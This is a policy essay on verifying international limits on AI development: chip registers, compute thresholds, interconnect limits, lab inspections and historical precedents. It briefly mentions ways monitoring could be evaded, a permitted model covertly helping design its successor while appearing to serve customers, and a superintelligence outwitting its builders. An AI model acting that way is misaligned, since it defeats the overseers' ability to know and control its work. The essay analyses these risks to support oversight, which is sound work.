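AI latency is especially hard to inspect because the chips that serve customers can also train models, and an owner can switch between the two largely by loading different software. Weights and code are files, so inspectors who find one copy can't tell how many others exist. They may find even less evidence of research, since a good idea can start with a small experiment on a few chips.

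*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why countries have managed to inspect some technologies with civilian uses but not others. It considers how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and if the technology is deeply embedded, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

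This argument builds on a trade-off described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020). Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that they show an enemy where to attack. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Battleships were easy to identify from a distance, because merchant ships don't have heavy armour and large guns. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore relied on each country's own intelligence services for verification. Nuclear plants are harder to assess from outside, but they are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so inspections reveal little else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also recognised that inspections would let the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give it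 less reason to attack.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspecting these spacecraft might have solved the problem, but the administration thought this could reveal too much about American forces and industry. Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in the "dead zone" when weapons are hard to tell apart from other equipment and inspections would reveal too much. Countries failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in the dead zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

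In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread in both sectors. They expect attempts to control AI to face insurmountable problems. Their prediction mostly concerns military AI systems, whose purpose an outsider could learn only by studying the software. A limit on training is easier to check in one respect, because it applies to civilian and military models alike. Inspectors don't have to work out what a model is for, but they do have to tell a large training run, which needs thousands of chips, from other work.

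Inspections could expose secrets, and this problem is as bad for a training limit as for a limit on military AI. A big data centre may hold customers' private data, a company's most valuable methods and some government work, all on the same machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but it expects severe political obstacles to regulating AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

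Vaynman and Volpe's historical evidence can't settle the question for AI. They studied 24 technologies and judged for themselves how distinguishable and embedded each one was. Only six, including nuclear technology, were hard to distinguish but not widely embedded, and countries reached agreements on three of those. They suggest policing what countries do with AI instead of what they possess, but other countries could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be little use in a pause. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that inspectors should ideally give warning before a cheater gains any meaningful advantage, and in Gan's model the time for doing so could run out quickly.

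### Registers of chips

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical inspectorate. Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

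Each country would have 120 days to gather these chips and register their location, type, number and connections, along with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the inspectorate had certified its destruction, so an owner couldn't write off good chips as scrap and keep them.

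New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and that Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for advanced logic chips. Inspectors could track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. China's growing domestic chip industry would need separate monitoring.

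The usefulness of a register depends on how well undeclared chips can be found. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult, so a site at their own limit of 16 is too small for them to be confident of finding. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of relying on intelligence agencies to spot secret data centres.

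Detection becomes doubtful at around 1,000 chips, which is also about the number at which breaking the draft treaty's training limit becomes practical. The treaty allows at most 10²⁴ operations for any ordinary training run, and 1,000 H100s could perform that many in about 29 days at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed in earlier examples.

### Limits on the size of a run

The draft treaty's rules for training depend on how many operations a run uses.

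| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports it first, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that they would have made SK Telecom's A.X K1, which used roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, illegal. The 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the 175-day timetable would be fifty times the limit. The inspectorate could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

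The limit on undeclared chips reinforces the rules. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at high efficiency would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do small experiments, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing afterwards is not yet good enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which covers verification methods, finds that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Slower AI development might let evaluators catch up.

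A limit on computing operations weakens as algorithms improve, because the same number of operations can produce more capable AI. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, and below one after three, to prevent the same capabilities. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the limit would have to fall below one chip within two years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, since inspectors would otherwise eventually have to monitor home computers.

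### Checks on what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the owner is running on them. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which a data centre records its work, inspectors check the record, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

Inspectors would have to account for almost all of a stock of chips' running time to rule out a single large training run. In 30 days, 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, or 4.8 per cent of that total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the month's chip-hours. If the run could be spread over a year, they would have to account for about 99.6 per cent of the year's.

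Inspectors could check the record by repeating samples of the declared work and comparing the results, but they would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Inspectors could also measure electricity use, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. This would reveal less about the owner's business, but a state determined to cheat might make one kind of work look like another.

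Limiting the connections between chips may be a better approach. Training usually requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of perhaps 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The data centre could then still be used to answer text queries but would be very inefficient for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

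The slow connections would also delay an owner who wanted to switch the chips to training a large model. The owner would first have to rewire the data centre, which would take time and be visible to inspectors on site. Software-based rules don't provide this delay. But slow connections would be less reliable against post-training, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, as a chatbot does. Their effectiveness also depends on current training methods, so the draft treaty would restrict research into training across widely separated chips.

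Even with perfect checks on training, inspectors would not know what finished models are doing. A permitted model could help design its successor while appearing to serve a customer. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. They warned that the longer models improved before governments reached an agreement, the harder monitoring would get, and that it might become impossible.

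### Mechanisms inside the chip

Chips might eventually provide evidence of their own location and use. A chip could prove roughly where it was by replying to servers around the world, because the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A more ambitious design puts a second, tamper-resistant processor beside the chip. This processor could save parts of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner had declared, and control which other chips the first chip communicated with.

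These devices could give a foreign government more confidence without letting its inspectors read everything. They don't cover chips that lack one, and a chip's owner can take the device apart in private. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues cited an estimate of two to five years for devices secure enough to use against capable states, and knew of no significant progress since. Their draft would require owners to switch chips off whenever inspectors couldn't otherwise verify how the chips were being used.

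Most published plans still rely on human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include short-notice inspections of suspicious places, and only four include on-chip mechanisms.

### Research and the people who do it

Restrictions on research are the hardest part of MIRI's draft treaty to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than 8 H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s is half the treaty's limit for undeclared chips, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the compute at which monitoring begins. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

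The other half needed more compute, and many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a larger one. A researcher trying to improve the best models will therefore often need a bigger test, which is easier to detect. The number of people to watch is also limited, since Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands have relevant skills and expects most of them to obey the law. He informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level.

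A reduction of that size would help a lot even if inspectors never caught the remaining researchers. If progress slowed in proportion to a 90 per cent cut in effort, the yearly saving in compute would fall from threefold to about 1.12-fold. The limit of 16 chips would then take ten years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in one. However, Scher calls his guess speculative, and a government running a secret programme would presumably exempt its own researchers from prosecution.

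Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. Resident auditors could watch the work at known laboratories, as American officials have done at nuclear power stations since 1978. An AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets if both countries trusted the system. Several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way, so that a secret project would need more people to lie.

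Employees and spies are more useful for finding undeclared laboratories. Scher suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. The American financial regulator has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010 under a similar programme. The treaty banning biological weapons had no proper inspection system, and the Soviet programme stayed hidden until defectors exposed it, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

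Tips from informants may arrive years late or not at all, so a lack of tips is weak evidence that a country is complying. Inspectors can follow up a tip only if they have the right to enter the site. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher points out that none has ever done so. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, a council that begins with only the United States and China would approve such inspections by consensus. Read alone, that article would let either country block an inspection of its own sites.

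AI systems may take over much of this research before any ban begins. They would be harder to find than human researchers, because their owner could copy them and run the smaller ones on ordinary computers. They can't defect or feel guilty in quite the way a Soviet scientist could, so a project that used them in place of people would have fewer potential whistleblowers. But constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person.

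### Inspectors inside the laboratories

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers, proposed a simpler approach called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to leading AI companies and could read, but not change, their internal messages, work logs and code. The essay argues that better technology would be welcome but that governments don't need to wait for it.

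Reading a company's plans would answer more questions than counting its chips. Inspectors could learn what the company was training, which projects it had paused and how quickly it could resume them. They might also learn something about the managers' intentions, if the managers wrote honestly to each other. They would not learn about an undeclared laboratory, or a decision that a government had not yet made.

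Scher and Thiergart partly support the essay's argument. They think most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. That access also brings the disclosure that Coe and Vaynman warned about. A Chinese inspector at a leading American laboratory would see the methods that Chinese developers most want to copy. In Gan's model, a follower catches up partly by learning from the leader, so an inspector who took those methods home would shorten the response window that inspection is supposed to protect.

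Earlier inspectors had much less access to secrets of this kind. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile plants, including one in Utah. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving the plants, but could not go inside. That was enough for missiles, which are large and have to leave through a gate. Checking vehicles would not catch a new training method, because a person can memorize it.

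AI laboratories would also need inspectors present far more often than nuclear sites do. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies arms control, counts about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. That can be enough for stored uranium, especially with cameras and seals in place between visits. AI laboratories would need permanent inspectors because their code changes every day. The centre expects an AI treaty to combine features of the missile treaty with those of the international bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites.

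### The size of a secret project

The AI Futures Project expects its proposal, Plan A, to miss some chips. It estimates that a covert Chinese project might divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, and one author puts the risk of such a project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent. Both figures are judgements, because nobody has tried to hide chips from an inspection system like this. They also depend on Plan A working broadly as intended, with governments tracing nearly all existing chips and controlling the supply of new ones. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam probably fails.

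How much a hidden 0.5 per cent of the world's compute matters depends on what everyone else is doing. If the world had compute equal to 20 million H100s, the hidden share would equal 100,000, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. Under Plan A, the legal projects would have about 200 times as much compute as the secret one, but under the MIRI draft, the secret run would be 500 times the legal limit.

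These figures rest on disputed assumptions. Forethought fears that a cheat could use AI systems to find flaws in the monitoring equipment. The cheat could then misuse declared chips as well as hidden ones, and the 0.5 per cent figure would be too low. Scher's evidence on research suggests that a secret team with few chips might find a much better training method, in which case its share of the world's compute would be a poor guide to the danger.

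Scher and colleagues, however, are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules could stop a rogue state even if countries keep their chips. A country that cheated would also have to protect its secret for years from foreign spies and its own employees. These considerations don't give a better estimate than 20 per cent, but they suggest the covert risk is neither negligible nor certain.

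### Limits on latency itself

A country could also break an agreement openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent this. If a government expelled the inspectors and started training, the other members would have to rely on sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt the project themselves. A declared data centre with 20,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 35 hours, possibly before the inspectors had left the country.

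A treaty could try to prevent this by limiting latency as well as development. The 2015 Iran deal similarly kept Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. For AI, negotiators would have to name a capability, estimate the smallest training run that could produce it, and limit the number of chips so that the run would take at least a year. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, the limit would be about 40,000 H100s per country. After a year, it would have to fall to about 13,000 if algorithms improved threefold, or to fewer than 7,000 if they improved sixfold.

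The United States and China would have to give up or disable most of their AI chips to meet such a limit. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided the extra time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. But their draft lets the council cap yearly chip production so that no country can stockpile chips before leaving the treaty.

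Inspectors could measure the chips, the factories' output and the time needed to restore fast connections. They would have more trouble with the other things that shorten breakout time, such as a trained team, a prepared data set or a half-finished model. A government with a half-finished model would need only half the training run. Inspectors could interview the team, but they could never prove that a government had deleted its last copy of the model's weights.

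## Where the nuclear comparison fails, and whether others fit better

Japan has stayed close to having a nuclear bomb for decades without building one, and several conditions keep that position stable. A finished bomb is easy to recognise, and making its material is slow physical work. A bomb built to an old design still works. The last stages of building one have almost no civilian use. Governments control the work, and a treaty forbids most of them from finishing it. AI meets none of these conditions fully, though it partly meets some.

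### Recognising the finished product

A rival's first superintelligence probably wouldn't leave a trace comparable to the fallout from a nuclear test, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. The essay describes how American and British weather aircraft picked up fallout on paper filters after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Even then, some senior American officials didn't believe the result until they saw more evidence. The United States also misjudged its rivals before Sputnik in 1957 and before the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, capable models. People might also take a long time to agree that a system counted as superintelligent.

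This contrast is somewhat overstated, because the filters detected an explosion, and a country can build bombs without exploding one. South Africa built six in secret, and its president confirmed this only in 1993, after the country had dismantled them. But the South African government knew what it had, while an AI developer may have to test a model for months after training to find out what it can do.

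A country holding back from advanced AI could cross its own line by accident, or its rivals could wrongly believe that it had. It could reduce both risks by naming tasks that its models must not be able to do and letting outsiders test them. These tests would be a poor substitute for a nuclear test, since a model might fail at a task only because the testers asked in the wrong way.

### The slow step and the moving target

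Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so AI has a slow physical step. But an actor with a working data centre has already completed it, just as Japan has already separated its plutonium. Japan would still need months to make a device. In the illustrative timetable, the AI developer would need about ten weeks for pre-training, or none if it could start from a published model. Rivals would get little warning, so to reassure them a hedger would have to make its chips slower to use, for example by limiting the connections between them.

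Ford argues that even total nuclear disarmament would leave some latency. If people could build the bomb from scratch once, they could do it again, and much more easily because they would know it was possible. This applies at least as well to AI, where a follower can often learn from the leader's published methods and answers.

An atomic bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city, whereas the ability to build frontier AI goes out of date within months. The value of nuclear latency also depends partly on how many weapons other countries have, though. Ford points out that when the two superpowers had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them, another country's ability to build a few probably seemed much less important than it does today. Latency came to matter more as the superpowers cut their arsenals. In AI the trend is the opposite, because a reserve of fixed size matters less as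 the leaders add compute.

A hedging state can either keep buying chips to keep up with advancing AI or choose a fixed target, such as a model good enough to process tax returns. The fixed target is much cheaper, but few foreign governments would take notice of it.

### Everyday use

Shaping plutonium into a bomb core has almost no civilian purpose, so a government that starts doing it reveals that it intends to build a weapon. Training a better model reveals very little about the developer's intentions, because it is ordinary commercial work.

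Ward-Jackson and McBride count peacetime usefulness as an advantage of AI latency, because the engineers and data centres would not be "idle reserves". They are right that this reduces the cost. Everyday work of this kind gives no clear signal of whether a country intends to build a model, but that matters little for Europe, which isn't trying to convince anyone that it never will. It is a serious problem for a country that has promised to hold back and needs others to believe it.

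AI's general usefulness can also delay the benefits of a new model. The Modern War Institute essay contrasts the atomic bomb, whose effect in 1945 was immediate and visible to everyone, with technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread. It cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's view that a state's ability to absorb such technologies often matters more than its ability to invent them.

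If Ding is right, a model built in a crisis would help only as fast as offices and hospitals could put it to work. The 175-day timetable allows 14 days for testing the model and putting it into service. That might be enough if staff already used similar models and their software could switch suppliers, but it would be far too little for a country whose offices and hospitals still used paper forms.

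### Control of the work

The US government isolated the Manhattan Project's scientists, whereas private companies lead AI development and many of them publish their models. A government may therefore be hedging with assets it doesn't control. A company could finish a model that the government wanted to postpone, or sell itself to a foreign owner shortly before the government needed it.

The Modern War Institute essay also points out that AI developers have to control the system itself, whereas nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. A superintelligent system might outwit its builders, or its safeguards might fail if an enemy fed it false data.

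A fast breakout is less attractive with AI than with nuclear weapons. A bomb built in a hurry does nothing until somebody sets it off, but a state that hurries to finish the world's most capable model might skip the tests that would show whether it was safe to run. This danger is much smaller for a sub-frontier model, because other developers will already have spent some time learning how similar models behave.

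### The norm against finishing

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan has made a legal promise not to build nuclear weapons, and other countries can check that it is keeping that promise. AI has no such treaty, so a country that stops short of building an advanced model gets little credit for it, and its rivals may assume that it couldn't afford to continue.

Ford thinks treaties do less to prevent breakout than arms controllers like to believe. The United Nations Security Council needs Russia and China to agree before it can punish a state that breaks out, and he doubts they now would. He puts more trust in deterrence, and finds an early version of it in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The plan assumed that guards could not stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own territory. It relied instead on other countries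 having similar plants, so that they could respond in kind.

Under that plan, latent countries would have deterred each other from building bombs, much as each country in a negotiated AI pause would rely on its ability to restart to deter the other. Ford doubts that such deterrence could be stable in a world with no nuclear weapons. The AI version might be even less stable, because a country that restarted development a month early might use its new models to speed up its research and widen its lead, whereas a country that started building bombs a month early might just have a few more than its rivals. The two cases are more alike if AI can't speed up research very much.

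Despite these differences, the Modern War Institute essay recommends reading the nuclear literature selectively, because no other part of strategic studies has examined mutual vulnerability, escalation and the spread of weapons in such depth. That is a good reason to borrow the literature's questions, but it doesn't show that Japan is the best model for an AI reserve. Other standby programmes provide better evidence about how quickly a reserve decays and whether it works when needed.

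### Soviet plants built to start on order

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, while starting a massive expansion of its own programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The following year it created Biopreparat, an organisation of about 40 research and production sites under civilian cover. Six of these were wartime mobilisation plants, which would make weapons in bulk only if the government ordered it in preparation for total war.

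The best-documented plant stood near Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) traces its history. Construction began in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology plant that supplied it with heat, electricity and some of its staff. The weapons plant took over anthrax work from a military site in Sverdlovsk, where an accidental release in 1979 had killed about 70 people. Its staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, and they kept in practice by doing research and making small quantities of anthrax. Western experts estimated that the plant could produce 300 tonnes in ten months once mobilised, but it never received the order to mobilise, so the estimate was never tested.

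The capability decayed quickly once the money stopped. Moscow cut construction funding in 1990 and ended its support after the Soviet Union collapsed, and many of the specialists left. Kazakhstan tried to turn the plant into a civilian drug company, but the cost of heating and maintaining the buildings made its products overpriced. By 1995 the company had halted production and cut the power. The equipment lasted much longer than the team. The United States paid to dismantle it, and the two main production and research buildings were not demolished until 2006, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”*.

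An abandoned AI project would decay in a different order, since its chips would go out of date but its stored weights would not deteriorate. Its data centre would also be much easier to reuse. The failed conversion at Stepnogorsk shows that dual-use equipment may not pay for itself, though this applies more to specialised plants than to computers.

Stepnogorsk, a Soviet biological weapons plant, was easier to hide than a plutonium programme, and in that respect it is closer to AI. The Soviet Union had signed a ban on biological weapons but kept a large programme going behind civilian institutes. A state making plutonium needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which are harder to disguise. A data centre that serves ordinary customers needs even less disguise than Stepnogorsk did.

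By 1988 the team at Stepnogorsk had already developed the weapon, and the plant kept in reserve only the capacity to produce it in large quantities. Similarly, an AI company with a finished, unreleased model holds in reserve only the ability to run it on a large scale. It could switch the chips that serve its customers to running millions of copies of the new model, perhaps within days. Rivals watching for a large training run would see nothing, because the company would have finished the run months before.

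### Vaccine plants kept ready for a pandemic

Ward-Jackson and McBride also compare AI latency to surge capacity, factories that can quickly raise output in wartime. The United States tried this with vaccines after the 2009 influenza pandemic, when vaccine arrived too late for much of the population. The government paid three contractors to set up standby plants. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the target as at least 50 million finished doses within four months of an influenza pandemic. The government spent about $400 million on building, equipment and training.

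The government then gave the plants almost no work. An internal review in 2018 found that two of the three were using none of their available capacity, and the third was using 7 per cent. Officials told GAO that keeping one plant ready would cost $30 million to $60 million a year, but the programme's orders before COVID-19 averaged about $4 million a year. The agency in charge avoided declaring plants ready, because it would then have owed them fees it couldn't pay. Private drug companies could have provided work, but some feared that the government would displace them in an emergency.

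One contractor had left the programme before COVID-19 arrived. The government paid more than $750 million to reserve capacity at the other two. One of them, Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, signed its contract in May 2020 and was making its first commercial batches by late July, although inspectors had already warned that the plant wasn't ready for commercial production.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) found that most of Emergent's temporary workers had little or no experience of making drugs. Batches became contaminated, in one case with ingredients from a different vaccine, and production stopped from April to July 2021. Regulators eventually released more than 180 million doses. The Select Subcommittee's August 2022 update put the number wasted at 525 million, so about a quarter of the doses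 in these counts were usable. Emergent disputed an earlier estimate of 400 million wasted doses (KFF Health News, *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*).

Idleness was probably not the only cause. Emergent's head of manufacturing said he had warned colleagues about quality "for a few years", and employees removed warning labels from containers just before an inspection. A better-run company might have coped, but GAO reports that without regular work the plants couldn't hire enough experienced people or test their equipment properly, and that making small trial batches hadn't prepared them for mass production.

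This is the closest precedent for a European AI reserve, and much of it is discouraging. It suggests that a standby team can start quickly and still take a year or more to produce something reliable. It also casts doubt on lending chips to firms and taking them back in a crisis, the cheapest way to hold them. Firms may stay away for the same reason drug companies did, or demand a large discount. They might object less, though, because they can move a computing job to another data centre more easily than a drug company can move production to another factory.

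Officials also found it hard to judge a plant's abilities when it wasn't making anything. An idle AI reserve would be hard to judge for the same reason, and its managers would have a strong incentive to describe it as ready. Secrecy matters less here than in the Soviet case, because the greater danger is that a government believes its reserve works when it doesn't.

AI has one large advantage over vaccines. A developer needs only one good set of weights, which it can then copy perfectly, while a vaccine factory has to get every batch right. A failed training run wastes time and money but doesn't affect the quality of the next one.

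The European Union has tried to avoid some of the American mistakes with vaccines. HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023) announced EU FAB, a network that reserves capacity for 325 million doses a year with established producers, including Pfizer. The companies must keep their staff trained and their supplies secure, and the European Commission can activate the network once the EU recognises an emergency. HaDEA (2022) gave the budget as €160 million a year, or about 49 cents per reserved dose.

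The AI equivalent would be a yearly fee to a company such as Mistral, which would keep training models for its own customers and give the government priority in a crisis. Its engineers would stay in practice without the government having to invent work for them. The government would depend on the company staying in business and under friendly ownership, but it would avoid the main American mistake of paying for buildings and then neglecting their staff.

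### Rockets as latent missiles

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also, with some changes, carry a warhead to another continent. In the early years the technology mostly moved from weapons to spaceflight. The Soviet Union flew its R-7 missile over its full range in August 1957 and used a version of it to launch Sputnik about six weeks later. The American space effort drew on a missile programme that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ballistic Missiles* describes as larger than the Manhattan Project. Decades later, converted Soviet SS-18 missiles launched two test modules for the American company Bigelow Aerospace, according to The Space Review.

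India went from satellite launcher to missile, which is the direction that matters for latency. In July 1980 it put a 35-kilogram satellite into orbit with a rocket called SLV-3. In May 1989 it tested Agni, a ballistic missile whose first stage came from that rocket. The work took almost nine years, but this is weak evidence about how fast a country could do it, because India wasn't rushing. The main extra requirement was a nose section that could survive re-entering the atmosphere, which a satellite launcher doesn't need.

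A country with a busy space industry probably won't lose the ability to build missiles through lack of practice, because its engineers build and fly full-size rockets for paying customers. In this respect, rockets are a better comparison for AI than plutonium. A company that sells general-purpose models also keeps its whole team in practice, and it might need only some further post-training to turn one of those models into a tool for cyberattacks. That would probably take weeks, so India's nine years is a poor guide to the speed of an AI breakout.

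The comparison fails most clearly on concealment. Other countries can see a rocket launch, even if they can't be sure what the rocket's owner plans to do with the technology, but a training run isn't visible in that way. A stolen model can also run in a thousand places, whereas a rocket is a single object that its owner uses once.

In 1987, seven governments agreed to restrict exports of any rocket that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whether the buyer planned to launch satellites or warheads. A limit on the size of AI training runs would also apply regardless of purpose. Unlike the limit on rockets, it would need regular tightening, because better algorithms let smaller training runs produce equally capable models.

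### What to keep from the nuclear comparison

Nuclear analysts separate what a country could do from what it intends to do, and they ask how long the remaining work would take. Both practices are just as useful for AI. Iran's case also shows that getting close to a dangerous capability can provoke an attack if rivals don't believe a country's promises. That lesson applies to AI too, but it matters mainly for actors that could plausibly reach the frontier.

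Japan's plutonium is a poor model for an AI reserve because it suggests that a country can build up an option once and then store it. The empty vaccine plants in the United States are a more useful example for a minister planning a fallback. The idea of a single threshold is also misleading, because AI capabilities arrive gradually and a developer can have some of the dangerous ones before anybody notices. Latency also may not deter an attack.

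The nuclear comparison fits a negotiated pause between superpowers better than the European reserve for which Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed it. An agreement could create several of the missing conditions by forbidding a specified step, putting private laboratories under government supervision, and restricting research to slow the frontier. But ordinary customers would still have uses for better models, so companies would still have good commercial reasons to build them. A finished model also wouldn't leave evidence as clear as the fallout from a nuclear test, so the two governments would have to watch these companies without a reliable sign that one of them had taken the forbidden step.
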